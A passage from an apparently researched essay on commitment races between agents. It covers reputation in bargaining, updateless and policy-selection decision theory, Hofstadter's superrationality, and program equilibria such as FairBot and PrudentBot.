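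The imitation can work even if Column isn't fooled. Suppose Column knows that Row is flexible, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row will still imitate tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling Column, and Column will play along because it gains too. Andreoni and Miller tested the theory in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted people's behaviour well.

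Replacing the fixed rule with an unusual preference gives a very different result. Suppose Column thinks Row may enjoy mutual cooperation more than taking advantage of someone, while everyone knows that Column has ordinary preferences. Column will defect in the last round. Row, expecting this, will defect too, because even someone who enjoys mutual cooperation doesn't enjoy being betrayed. The same reasoning then rules out cooperation in each earlier round, back to the first. Kreps and colleagues find that such doubts about preferences can support cooperation only if each player has them about the other, and even then mutual defection remains possible. This supports Nesov's distinction between behaviour and preference, because a player who merely likes cooperation still responds to what it expects the other to do, while a player stuck with tit-for-tat will reward cooperation whatever it expects.

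Imitation is more harmful in bargaining. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two bargainers, each of whom may be a stubborn type that always demands the same share and refuses anything less. A flexible bargainer picks a stubborn type to imitate. If the two demands are incompatible, each bargainer waits for the other to give in.

Suppose two players are dividing 10, stubborn players always demand 7, and each side thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the other is stubborn. Each day's delay makes any agreement worth 1 percent less. A flexible player gets 3 by giving in, so waiting another day loses it 0.03. If the other side gives in first, it gets 7, a gain of 4. Waiting therefore breaks even if the other side has a 0.75 percent chance of giving in that day. In equilibrium, flexible players give in just often enough to keep each side's daily chance at that level, and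 half of the disputes last more than 46 days. After about 614 days, every flexible player has given in, so anyone still holding out is stubborn.

A flexible player expects only 3 units, since giving in at once is among its best options. The two players could have split the 10 evenly on the first day, so more than 4 units are wasted. The waste is just as large if only one player in a million is stubborn, because flexible players can pretend to be stubborn for longer when the stubborn type is rarer.

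However, the waste depends on both sides making the same demand. Suppose Ann demands 7 and Bob demands 6, and each may be a stubborn type with that demand. Ann would still get 4 by giving in, while Bob would get only 3. To keep each other willing to wait, a flexible Bob has to give in at a rate of 1.33 percent a day and a flexible Ann at 1 percent. Holding out is therefore stronger evidence of stubbornness from Bob than from Ann, so in equilibrium Ann gives in immediately about 68 percent of the time. Bob gets about 5.05 on average and Ann gets 4. If only one player in a million is stubborn, Ann gives in immediately about 97 percent of the time.

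A more modest demand is easier to defend, so flexible players move towards demands that are nearly compatible. Abreu and Gul prove that delay almost disappears if stubborn types are rare and varied enough. Each side's share then depends on how patient it is relative to the other, so a bargainer who is twice as impatient as the other gets a third of what they are dividing. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008) added stubborn types to a bargaining experiment, and the other participants did imitate them.

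These models assume that both players know which stubborn types exist and how common they are. Two agents that commit while knowing little about each other lack this shared knowledge. They may also be able to bind themselves permanently. In Abreu and Gul's model, by contrast, disputes nearly always end because flexible players can always give in later.

### Having a preference and adopting one

The owner in the quantity game prefers profit and adopts a preference for sales by writing it into a contract. Changing the consequences distinguishes the two preferences, as it distinguished general agents from special-purpose things. If the firms begin to compete on price, the owner will rewrite the contract to discourage sales but will want profit as much as before. The adopted preference is a move in the game, as the house buyer's bet was. An owner who adopts such a preference before learning what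 the rival has done takes the same risk as anyone else who commits early.

Nesov's claim that a general agent is committed only to its preference must refer to the preference the agent already has. If it also covered preferences the agent adopts, it would rule out nothing. We can describe any fixed behaviour as a preference, as Kreps and colleagues note of their tit-for-tat player, so an agent free to adopt any preference could commit itself to any behaviour.

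On that reading, the claim is more plausible but less reassuring for the agent. An owner that leaves its manager to maximise profit has made no commitment beyond its preference, and its manager can use everything it learns. Against a rival that has adopted the best distortion, the owner earns 5.06, the lowest profit in the table. The rival gains because this manager responds sensibly to what it knows. A general agent can therefore stay out of the race and still do worse because others commit.

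Evolved preferences show that an agent can also benefit from a commitment it never chose. Someone who resents unfair offers would still resent them when doing so was not to their advantage. This resentment works as a commitment because it existed before the bargaining began. Selection among earlier people created it, as the owner creates a preference with a contract, so the person did not have to give up any knowledge to acquire it.

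Preferences and commitments are hardest to tell apart in an agent that can rewrite itself, as Kokotajlo imagines. Suppose the owner could turn itself into someone who cares about sales. It would then have no reason to change back, even if the market changed and the old preference would have served it better. Nesov's description of a general agent committed only to its own goal fits the owner both before the change, when that goal is profit, and after it, when the goal is sales. But the decision to change is a commitment, and the owner has to make it with whatever it knows about its rival at the time.

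## Why committing first can cost an agent its knowledge

Nesov concluded in 2019 that a general agent loses all its knowledge when it tries to out-commit others, because it hasn't made that knowledge part of what it is. Nesov put this in one sentence, which we can spell out in five steps.

1. To come before others in logical time, an agent must choose from a state that does not depend on what they do.
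2. Others may try to come earlier still. The agent then has to choose from an even earlier state, and each step back removes more of what it has worked out.
3. However far back the agent goes, it keeps only what makes it the thing it is.
4. For a general agent, that is its preference alone.
5. A general agent that goes back far enough therefore chooses without its knowledge.

The special-purpose things in Nesov's example don't lose knowledge by committing early. DefectBot never had any to lose. A predictor's method of working out what its target will do is part of what the predictor is, so it keeps that method however early it commits.

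The race gives agents a reason to commit earlier and earlier. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo describes strong incentives for best-responders to turn themselves into updateless agents as soon as possible. The sooner they change, the fewer commitments they will already have learned about and have to give in to.

### What the missing knowledge is worth

We can use the split-10 game to calculate the loss. Suppose that with probability q, an agent's opponent is a best-responder, which will write 1 once it learns that the agent has committed to 9. Otherwise the opponent insists on 5 whatever the agent does. If the agent waits instead of committing, the two settle on 5 each.

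| What the agent does | Average payoff | Payoff if q is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 5 | 5 |
| Commits to 9 without knowing the type | 9q | 5.4 |
| Learns the type, then chooses | 9q + 5(1 − q) | 7.4 |

Committing blind is better than waiting when q is above 5/9, the same threshold as in the stupid winner paradox. When q is 60 percent, committing blind earns on average 0.4 more than waiting and 2 less than choosing with knowledge of the opponent's type. The difference of 2 comes entirely from opponents that insist on 5, because the blind agent writes 9 against them and gets nothing, whereas an informed agent would write 5 and get 5.

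But the agent may not be able to get the 7.4. To do so, it has to demand 9 from opponents that will give way and 5 from the rest. Its demand then depends on the opponent's type, which the opponent can choose. An opponent that foresees this policy gets 1 if it is the kind that gives way and 5 if it insists, so it will insist. If every best-responder does this, the agent gets only 5, less than it could expect from committing blind.

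Not every opponent will be able to do this. Let s be the share of best-responders that foresee the policy and start insisting. With q at 0.6, the agent then earns 5 + 2.4 × (1 − s), compared with 5.4 from committing blind. Using the knowledge is therefore worse only when more than five sixths of the opponents that would otherwise give way can predict the agent and adapt.

Milder policies have the same weakness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "equilibrium"*, an essay about bargaining between AI systems, imagines that Alice and Bob each write a program to bargain for them. Bob could have his program lower its demand if it finds that the two demands are incompatible. Alice would then gain by having her program demand more from any program with such a clause. So Bob might leave the clause out if he is willing to risk a conflict.

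Now suppose both players in the split-10 game put q at 0.6 and commit blind. Both write 9 and get nothing, though each expected 5.4 and both could have had 5 by waiting. Like the drivers in Chicken, they could still clash if they allowed for this possibility but underestimated it. Suppose each thinks there is a chance b that the other has also committed to 9, and keeps q at 0.6 if the other has not. Committing then earns 5.4 × (1 − b) on average. Waiting earns 5 × (1 − b) + b, because a player that waits can still accept the remaining 1 unit. Committing looks better as long as b is below 2/7 (about 29 percent). Two players that each put the chance at 20 percent will clash, and either would have waited if it had known how the other was reasoning.

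Committing blind is risky even when the agent has the odds right. In the example, it brings nothing 40 percent of the time. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, compares agents that commit blind to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth. Such gamblers tend to be ruined sooner than those who follow the Kelly rule, which sizes bets so that wealth grows fastest in the long run. For the same reason, agents that keep learning might outlast those that stake everything on their prior. Soto adds that the agents that keep learning might instead lose most of their resources to others that exploit them.

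### How much an agent has to give up

An agent that wants to commit before its rivals has to choose without relying on what they will do. It does not obviously have to ignore what it knows about chemistry or arithmetic too. The LessWrong post *Doubts about Updatelessness* gives an example in which learning more before choosing a policy clearly helps.

The example is a small counterfactual mugging with two binary digits. The first is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it 75 percent of the time. If the second digit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If it is 1, Omega pays the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid the $1 had the digit been 0. The agent may look at the first digit before it chooses a policy.

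An agent that doesn't look should agree to pay, which earns ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50 on average. An agent that looks can agree to pay only if the first digit is 1, which earns ½ × (¾ × $2 − ¼ × $1) = $0.625 on average, so looking is worth 12.5 cents.

This works because Omega keeps the first digit fixed when it considers what the agent would have done if the second had been 0. If Omega instead imagined both digits as 0, the agent that looks would refuse to pay in that imagined case, so it would never receive the $2. It would still sometimes pay, and would lose 12.5 cents on average. It would do better to choose its policy before looking.

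The post derives a general rule from this. Let x be the information that stays the same in every case the predictor imagines, and let EU(f | x) be the expected utility of policy f given x. Then

average over x of [max over f of EU(f | x)] ≥ max over f of [average over x of EU(f | x)].

The left side is what the agent gets if it learns x and then chooses a policy, and the right side is what it gets if it chooses first. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that knows x can still pick the policy it would have picked without knowing x. An agent should therefore learn everything it won't be penalised for knowing before it chooses its policy. The proof uses ordinary probabilities, so it does not strictly cover logical uncertainty, but according to the post, much the same should hold there.

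If that is right, an agent can move first without losing everything it knows, as the human does in the stupid winner paradox. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the human as having a kind of "epistemic high ground", because the human moves first in logical time and still knows the one fact that matters about the machine.

It is harder to say which knowledge is safe. Soto points out that an agent can learn something about what its rivals will do just by thinking about the basic incentives in a game, without observing or simulating them. The game theory an agent needs in order to commit sensibly is therefore also knowledge about the other players.

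An agent also can't easily remove one piece of mathematical knowledge and leave the rest. *Doubts about Updatelessness* considers an advanced reasoner with many ways to work out a digit of pi. Some are well-known methods, and others estimate the digit indirectly or check the reasoner's own work for errors. To make the reasoner ignorant of the digit or give it a false belief about the digit, someone would have to interfere with all of these methods, then with everything connected to them, and eventually with all of mathematics. Going back to an earlier stage of reasoning avoids this problem, but it removes everything the agent has worked out since, including what was harmless, which supports Nesov's claim that going back removes a great deal.

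The claim that a general agent keeps only its preference is weaker. Preference alone doesn't give an agent a reason to commit, so an agent that had lost all its knowledge would have no reason to join the race. In the split-10 example, an agent that wants as many units as possible will commit if it puts q at 0.6 and wait if it puts q at 0.5. An agent with no beliefs about q could still compare the worst outcome of each option. That comparison favors waiting, which leaves it with at least 1 even against an opponent that has committed to 9, while committing to 9 can leave it with nothing.

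After the retreat, the agent must therefore still have a prior as well as a preference. It loses what it has learned since it held that prior, and the prior may have been bad. Soto gives the example of a scared agent that has thought about commitment races for three seconds. It has learned that committing might benefit it, but doesn't yet know what it might be overlooking.

### A weak early self and a strong later one

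An updateless agent can still act on what it learns later, as long as its early self chose the policy for doing so. In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Scott Garrabrant explains why this is easy for observations and hard for the results of computation.

In the standard models of updateless choice, the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only by observing. It is therefore as capable at the beginning as it will ever be. It can choose a complete policy that its later selves can follow without thinking.

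An agent that also learns by computing becomes more capable over time. Its early self cannot hold a policy that covers everything it might later work out. A table with a row for every combination of 40 yes-or-no results would need more than a trillion rows. The early self has to choose a complicated program to run later instead, without understanding what that program will do.

Garrabrant compares this to any case in which a limited agent has to direct a more powerful one, as when a person directs an AI system. The limited agent starts out in control because it designs the powerful one, but cannot easily stay in control. Garrabrant argues that the same "center of control" has to direct all of an agent's earlier and later selves to prevent conflict between them. This center must be simple enough for the early self to follow, and the later self must use its greater abilities to serve it.

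A simple preference is not enough to fill this role. If the early self tells the later one to do whatever best serves the preference given everything it knows, the later self becomes a best-responder, and rivals will exploit it. To avoid this, the early self has to limit how the later one may use what it learns about others, and it has to set those limits before it knows what the later self could learn.

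Demski proposed a practical way of doing this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). Let P(n) be the beliefs that a logical inductor, the market-like algorithm described earlier, holds after n steps of computation. The agent first runs the inductor for a smaller number of steps, f(n), and uses those early beliefs to choose a policy π. The policy is itself a program, which takes the later beliefs as its input:

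π = the policy with the highest expected utility according to P(f(n))

action = π(P(n))

The agent has to choose only its policy early. It keeps learning up to step n, and its action can depend on anything in P(n).

The policy the agent chooses then depends on f. Suppose the agent has a million steps in all and faces counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi. If f(n) is the square root of n, it chooses its policy after 1,000 steps. If the digit takes 5,000 steps to compute, the agent will agree to pay, because it still thinks odd and even are equally likely. If the digit takes only 500 steps, the agent will already know that it is on the losing side and will choose to refuse. With an f that grows more slowly, such as the logarithm to base 2, the agent chooses after about 20 steps, before it could know either digit. But by then it may also not have worked out that Omega keeps its promises.

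Demski regards this as a trade-off. A slower f lets the agent behave updatelessly about more facts, but its policies take longer to become reasonable. The agent has to take wilder possibilities seriously if it is to pay even when the digit is easy to compute.

The method also handles the "agent simulates predictor" problem. Suppose the predictor can run the inductor for more than f(n) steps, but for far fewer than n. It can then work out which policy the agent chooses, but not everything the agent does later. At step f(n), the agent doesn't know what the predictor will do and expects the prediction to match its policy, so it chooses to take one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95 percent sure the agent will take one box, the agent can choose a policy of taking both just under 5 percent of the time.

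An agent may have to choose its policy before it has worked out that it exists. Demski imagines a creator who builds an agent to plant flowers and runs it only if its code shows that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Once it knows that it exists, it has no reason to plant anything. It therefore needs to choose its policy before then, which it can't do if its axioms already describe the agent. So building knowledge into an agent would keep that knowledge from being lost, but it can also do harm.

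Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" and offers no principled way to choose f. One reader suggested using the even earlier beliefs at step f(f(n)) to decide how the beliefs at step f(n) should choose the policy. Soto replied that extra layers give more protection against learning too much too soon, but leave the decision to an even more ignorant earlier self. Soto thinks no general method can find the right stopping point, because an agent would have to know in advance which information to use, and it could only know that by thinking for a long time or happening to start with the right prior.

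Choosing f also requires some idea of how hard various facts are to work out. In a related discussion, one participant argued that an agent too weak to compute a digit of pi is also too weak to prove that the digit is hard to compute, so as far as it can tell, the answer might be a few steps away. Another replied that the agent could guess from experience that the digit is hard to compute, much as cryptographers rely on certain problems being hard without proof. That seems reasonable for digits of pi but less convincing for a rival's strategy, since an agent that has just begun to think has little experience of rivals.

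Two agents that both use policy selection can still race. Each may want to choose its policy at an earlier step than the other, so both have a reason to adopt a slower f. Demski doesn't work out what would happen but expects the result to change dramatically if the two use different versions of f. Soto thinks real agents resemble a variation in which the small early agent also keeps learning, though much more slowly than the large one it directs. The large agent then follows one policy for a long time, but the small one may eventually change it.

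### Knowing something without acting on it

In a 2024 exchange with Soto, Yudkowsky argued that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, because they react to what they learn in the way their past selves would have wanted. The only exception would be if some perverse agent set out to punish them for learning something, and that agent would have to lose by doing so.

Soto accepted the point about learning but replied that the trade-off is over whether the agent's actions should depend on what it learns. Greater dependence lets the agent respond well in some situations but lets other agents exploit it in others. The agent has to decide from its prior how much dependence to allow, and agents with different priors may decide differently and clash.

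Suppose the agent in the split-10 example learns that its opponent insists on 5. The information itself does no harm, because the agent can still write 9, as it would have without knowing. It loses only if its policy is to ask for less from opponents that insist, since best-responders will then insist too. These best-responders are not perverse in Yudkowsky's sense, because insisting gets them 5 instead of 1. Yudkowsky is therefore right that the agent needn't avoid learning its opponent's type, but the agent still can't count on getting 7.4.

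Another participant in the discussion suggested that an agent could learn everything and then decide which information to use. At worst, it could act as it would have without the information. Soto thinks the same problem then arises for the decision about what to use. If that decision depends on all the information, others can exploit the dependence. If it doesn't, the agent has chosen its policy in advance.

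Nesov later described how an agent can choose in advance without staying ignorant. The agent first chooses a policy for responding to what others do, without using anything it may know about what they do. It can then immediately apply the policy to that knowledge. In "agent simulates predictor", it might adopt the policy "take one box whatever the simulation shows", run the simulation, see that the box is full and still leave the $1,000 behind. This turns the problem into the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, which updateless agents already handle well.

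On this account, a powerful agent has a reason to choose its policy by simple reasoning, even though it could do better calculations, because weaker agents can follow that reasoning. Nesov therefore sees the agent as delaying its use of some knowledge so that others can see how its actions depend on theirs, and doubts that it is trading learning against not learning. The delay helps only if the others believe that the agent set the knowledge aside, so Dai's objection about unused computing power applies here too.

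Under staged updating, an agent can "lose" its knowledge without forgetting it, because the knowledge comes too late to affect its choice of policy. The agent can still use the knowledge wherever the policy allows. For example, an agent that has committed to 9 and then recognises an opponent that insists on 5 will still write 9, even though it knows it will get nothing.

How much an agent loses by committing first depends on what it could foresee when it chose. Soto gives the example of an agent that wants to be updateless about the trillionth digit of pi in case it meets Omega. If the agent knew that the digit would otherwise matter only when a quiz-show host asked for it, it could adopt a policy of computing the digit for the host and ignoring it for Omega, and lose nothing. Usually, though, an agent can't list the situations in which a fact will be useful, and may not have thought of the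 fact at all. If it commits to a policy early, it will then use what it learns poorly or be unable to use it.

So the 2019 argument needs a weaker conclusion. A general agent that commits first keeps its preference, its early prior and any later knowledge that its policy tells it how to use, but it gives up the chance to improve the policy as it learns more. This is still a serious loss for two agents that commit to 9 after a few moments' thought, since both may later understand exactly why they are about to get nothing and be unable to change their policies.

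Yudkowsky expects highly capable agents to avoid such outcomes. Soto is less confident, because some tasks get harder as the agents involved get smarter. Beating a human at Go doesn't get harder as a machine improves, but beating a copy of itself does. Soto thinks reaching an efficient bargain is more like playing a copy. Smarter agents will find more reliable ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share. The analogy doesn't show which of these abilities will grow faster. Soto grants that the ability to cooperate might, but considers this a further assumption that needs its own support.

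### Updating on computations but not on observations

One participant in the exchange with Soto proposed that an agent should be updateless about what it observes but should always use the results of its own calculations. Such an agent would still pay Omega when an ordinary coin landed the wrong way, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. According to the proposal, commitment races would then end in a reasonable way because agents wouldn't try to commit before they had thought.

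A known drawback of the proposal is that an agent following it refuses to pay when Omega's coin is a digit of pi that the agent has already computed. The proposal's defender accepted this, arguing that such cases are probably rare and that an agent expecting one could bind itself in another way, such as by building another agent. Soto answered that bargaining can produce equivalent cases. The agent would also have to decide, before thinking much, whether to bind itself, which is the original problem again.

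Soto also questioned whether calculation and observation can be cleanly separated. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued against a sharp line between truths that depend only on meaning and those that depend on how the world is. The proposal's defender replied that an agent's designer can still draw the line by specifying the agent's prior over possible worlds and the channel through which it observes. Anything that comes through the channel is an observation, and anything the agent works out internally is a calculation.

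That rule may be enough to define the agent, but its distinction between seeing a commitment and predicting it seems arbitrary in a race. In Chicken, a driver that follows the rule may keep going straight after seeing the other driver throw the steering wheel out of the window, because its policy was to ignore such displays. If it works out in advance that the other driver will do this, however, it treats the commitment as settled and swerves. Rivals would then have a reason to be easy to predict, so that the driver learned of their commitments by calculation.

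The rule works well if everyone follows it. In the split-10 game, players that always think before choosing would wait and get 5 each. But if a share c of opponents commit to 9 first, a player that computes this and accepts the remaining 1 earns 5 − 4c on average, or 3.8 if c is 30 percent. It keeps all its knowledge and never clashes, but every opponent that commits first gets 9. Soto doubts that all advanced agents would give up the chance to exploit others in this way, particularly if some make commitments before their beliefs have time to converge.

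Researchers can also use existing AI systems to study whether an agent benefits from predicting its counterpart. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) examines this question for agents whose interests partly conflict and which influence one another without communicating or having any other causal effect on each other. In a comment on other experiments with language models, Chan warns against relying on goodwill without the ability to predict. Other models may exploit a model that cooperates only because it expects them to reason as it does, and Chan cites some evidence that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, is vulnerable in this way.

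## Superrational cooperation under a commitment race

A model that cooperates because it expects others to reason as it does is following an argument that Anatol Rapoport made in the 1960s and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named superrationality in 1983. If the argument is sound, it might stop a commitment race, because an agent tempted to commit early would expect the other agent to be giving in to the same temptation.

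### Hofstadter's argument

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a letter he sent to twenty friends. Each had to answer C for cooperate or D for defect without consulting anyone, and that answer would be their move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected, but any one person would earn more by defecting, whatever the others did.

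Hofstadter argues that if reason alone settles the question, it must give every player the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different states both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Then either everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Each player gets $57 if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects, so a rational player cooperates. No player's choice causes anyone else's. Similarly, a child who corrects 49 to 39 doesn't change what the other child wrote, but does get a better idea of what it was. Hofstadter would therefore cooperate even if the other nineteen answers were already on the table in sealed envelopes.

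Superrational cooperation requires players to reason alike and face the same choice. They must also know this about each other, know that the others know it, and so on. Hofstadter includes this mutual knowledge in his definition of superrational players, who take into account that they belong to a group of superrational players. A player who regards the others' choices as independent of its own should defect, however many of them it expects to cooperate.

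Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15. One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, came close to Hofstadter's reasoning. Buresh felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that the others felt the same, and predicted six or seven cooperators. Buresh then treated that number as fixed and defected. The result suggests that intelligent people often don't satisfy the premises of Hofstadter's argument, but it doesn't refute the argument, which is about players who do. Hofstadter regretted not stressing in the letter that all the players were rational.

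### Waiting in Chicken

Hofstadter also considered players who choose at random. If two players each cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p² dollars. This is highest when p is 1, so they should cooperate with certainty.

Hofstadter didn't apply this method to Chicken, but we can apply it to the timing game described earlier, in which each driver either commits to going straight or waits. If both commit with the same probability p, each expects

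3(1 − p)² + (5 + 1) × p(1 − p) − 10p² = 3 − 13p².

This is highest when p is 0, so both drivers wait and get 3, compared with about 2.69 for drivers who choose independently. An independent driver who expects the other to wait can gain 2 by committing. A superrational driver can't count on that gain, because it expects that if it has a reason to commit, the other driver will commit for the same reason.

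Whether superrational drivers always wait depends on the payoffs. Here, a driver who commits alone gains exactly as much as the other loses, compared with both waiting. If going straight alone were worth 7 instead of 5, each driver's expected payoff would be 3 + 2p − 15p². They would then do best to go straight with probability p = 1/15, and they would crash about once in 225 games.

Hofstadter's "Platonia dilemma" is a more extreme case. Twenty people may each send a telegram, and the sender wins a billion dollars if exactly one telegram arrives, so nobody wins if they all send one or none of them does. Superrational players would each roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if a chosen number came up, which gives about a 38 percent chance that somebody wins. Those whose number doesn't come up must hold back, even though they have nothing to lose by sending one. Superrational players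 may therefore need to bind themselves, though to a rule they all share.

Similarity between players can also spread doubt. In a puzzle by Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, each of twenty people can push a button and receive $100 for certain. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Hofstadter would hold back. But a player who notices a slight doubt should suspect that the others share it, which is a stronger reason to push. Pushing has the higher expected payoff once each of the others is more than about 11 percent likely to push. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and suspects that quick thinkers would give in to it sooner than slow ones.

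In the Chicken timing game, doubt has the opposite effect. A driver who fears that the other will commit has a reason to wait and keep the option to swerve. A driver is tempted to commit when confident that the other will wait. Superrational drivers therefore have to resist exploiting the restraint they expect from each other, as players do in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Programs that read each other

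Hofstadter doesn't say exactly how alike two reasoners must be. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a more exact setting, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses a move. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could gain by replacing their own program, which makes it a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs.

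A simple example is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with programs whose code is identical to its own. With Hofstadter's payoffs, two CliqueBots get $3 each, and a player who submits anything else against CliqueBot gets at most $1. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that CliqueBot would defect against a copy of itself that differed only by an added comment.

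*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more tolerant program called FairBot. It cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

The outcome between two FairBots is less obvious, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their code. Vladimir Slepnev used Löb's theorem to show that they cooperate. According to this theorem, PA proves X whenever it proves the statement "if PA proves X, then X is true".

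Let A be the claim that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the claim that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If PA proves A, then B is true, because the second FairBot cooperates when there is a proof of A. In the same way, if PA proves B, then A is true.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it also proves A and B separately. By step 1, both are then true.
3. PA can verify steps 1 and 2 from the programs' code. It therefore proves "if PA proves 'A and B', then A and B are true".
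4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each FairBot has the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

A real program can't search forever, but a version that searches only for proofs up to some length also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues checked this result in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. Duclaux and colleagues show that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout both programs also swaps the moves they make. Making this swap in FairBot gives a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other defects. Two such programs defect against each other if their search limits are high enough, even though their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. Two programs that reason identically can therefore still reach the worse of two symmetric outcomes.

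FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms. It also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. So they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

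FairBot is closer to a special-purpose program than to a general agent under the earlier test of changed consequences. Its code doesn't take payoffs into account, so two FairBots would still cooperate if mutual cooperation became worse than mutual defection. FairBot also loses no knowledge by committing early, because its method of studying opponents is part of what it is. The general agent is the player who submits FairBot, and that player has to choose a program before knowing what the others will submit.

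The same goes for Chicken. Suppose both drivers submit a program that swerves if it can prove the other will swerve, and otherwise goes straight. By the same argument from Löb's theorem, both programs swerve. Neither driver can gain by replacing their program, because the other program never swerves for one that goes straight. In another program equilibrium, one program always goes straight and the other always swerves. If one driver submits the conditional program and the other submits "always go straight", they crash.

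Barasz and colleagues leave open what to do in games with more than one superrational outcome. FairBot-like programs turn these games into bargaining problems but don't solve them. On whether intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, they write, "In a word, no, not yet." They consider perfectly reliable exchange of source code their most artificial assumption.

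### What a race takes away

Duclaux and colleagues show how much program equilibrium depends on what the programs can learn about each other. Suppose each player can change what its program does without changing what the other program learns about it. If neither program chooses at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are then those of the original game. Both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in Chicken one driver goes straight while the other swerves. Testing a program on sample inputs doesn't solve the problem, because it may behave differently on untested inputs. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, programs that could learn more about each other sustained more cooperation.

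Unlike a best-responder in a race, FairBot can study its opponent safely, because it never yields to a defector. But it has this protection only because somebody fixed its policy beforehand.

Superrationality requires less information than program equilibrium. Hofstadter's players never see each other's choices and need to know only that they reason alike. Neither Hofstadter nor Nesov discusses how a commitment race affects this knowledge, but we can infer some of the effects.

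To find out whether a rival reasons as it does, an agent has to study the rival, and may learn what the rival has committed to. Acting on what it finds also lets others exploit it. If a driver waits only for those it recognises as similar, a rival can gain by seeming similar and then going straight, which gives the rival 5 and the driver 1. A driver that commits early to avoid this gives up the chance to recognise a real partner, and so can lose the knowledge that would have allowed it to cooperate.

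Nesov argues that an agent that goes back far enough keeps only its preference. Two agents with different preferences may then have too little in common for either's choice to be evidence about the other's. This is an inference from Nesov's argument, and it would be too strong to say that different preferences always prevent correlated choices. Hofstadter's players had different preferences, since each wanted money for itself. They needed to share a way of reasoning and a symmetric position. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld likewise argues that agents with different values can still make correlated decisions about whether to cooperate.

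As argued in the previous section, an agent that commits early also keeps its prior and its method of deciding. Two copies of one program would share both however early they committed, but agents with separate origins might start from different priors. Even if they happened to reason alike, they might commit before learning that they did.

However, some ignorance helps agents cooperate. Oesterheld calls lack of knowledge "evidential power" because an agent's own choice is stronger evidence about others when it has little other evidence about them. In Wei Dai's example of two similar agents, the stronger one loses its reason to cooperate once it has computed what the weaker one will do. A superrational agent therefore needs to know how its partner reasons without basing its own decision on the partner's actual decision. This is hard because an agent that understands its partner's reasoning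 in enough detail can work out the decision.

The players' positions may also differ too much for "the same choice" to have a clear meaning. In the earlier example of two systems dividing 10 units, the second could use only 6. They can't simply make identical demands, but they could choose the same formula for fairness. Superrational players would reject the rule "insist on whichever formula favours me", since both would get nothing if both followed it. But rejecting that rule doesn't settle which of the two formulas they should adopt.

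### Holding back together

Even if two agents know little about each other, their haste may be correlated. On this basis, Dai warned Yudkowsky in 2009 that similar agents that follow timeless decision theory may all hold back from using their computing power. In this theory, which Yudkowsky proposed, an agent treats its decision as the result of a computation that others may share. When Kokotajlo described commitment races ten years later, Dai recalled this point and suggested that the correlation might stop agents from racing to think as little as possible.

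In the split-10 game, even a small chance that the opponent reasons the same way could make waiting better. In the earlier example, a player expected 5.4 from committing to 9, and 5 from waiting. Suppose it now thinks there is a chance r that the opponent reasons the same way and will make the same choice. Two players who both commit get nothing, so committing is worth 5.4 × (1 − r), while waiting is still worth 5. Waiting is better once r exceeds about 7.4 percent.

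Earlier, a player who saw a 20 percent chance that its rival had independently committed still did better by committing. Waiting against such a rival leaves the player with only 1, but a rival that reasons the same way as the player will also wait, and both get 5. Even a small chance that the two reason alike can therefore prevent a clash.

Dai didn't think this settled the matter, because it would be very hard to decide how long an AI system should think before committing on the basis of such correlations. The agent also has to notice the correlation before it commits, and one that commits within its first second may never consider that similar agents are about to do the same.

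### One defector among cooperators

Superrational agents can do well as a group while an outsider does better than any of them. Dai's original example, known as 2TDT-1CDT, has two agents that follow timeless decision theory and one that follows causal decision theory. Two of the three, chosen at random, play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing whom they face. With Hofstadter's payoffs, a timeless agent expects $1.50 if both timeless agents cooperate and $1 if both defect, so it cooperates. The causal agent defects and gets $5 whenever it plays, compared with the $3 it would get by cooperating.

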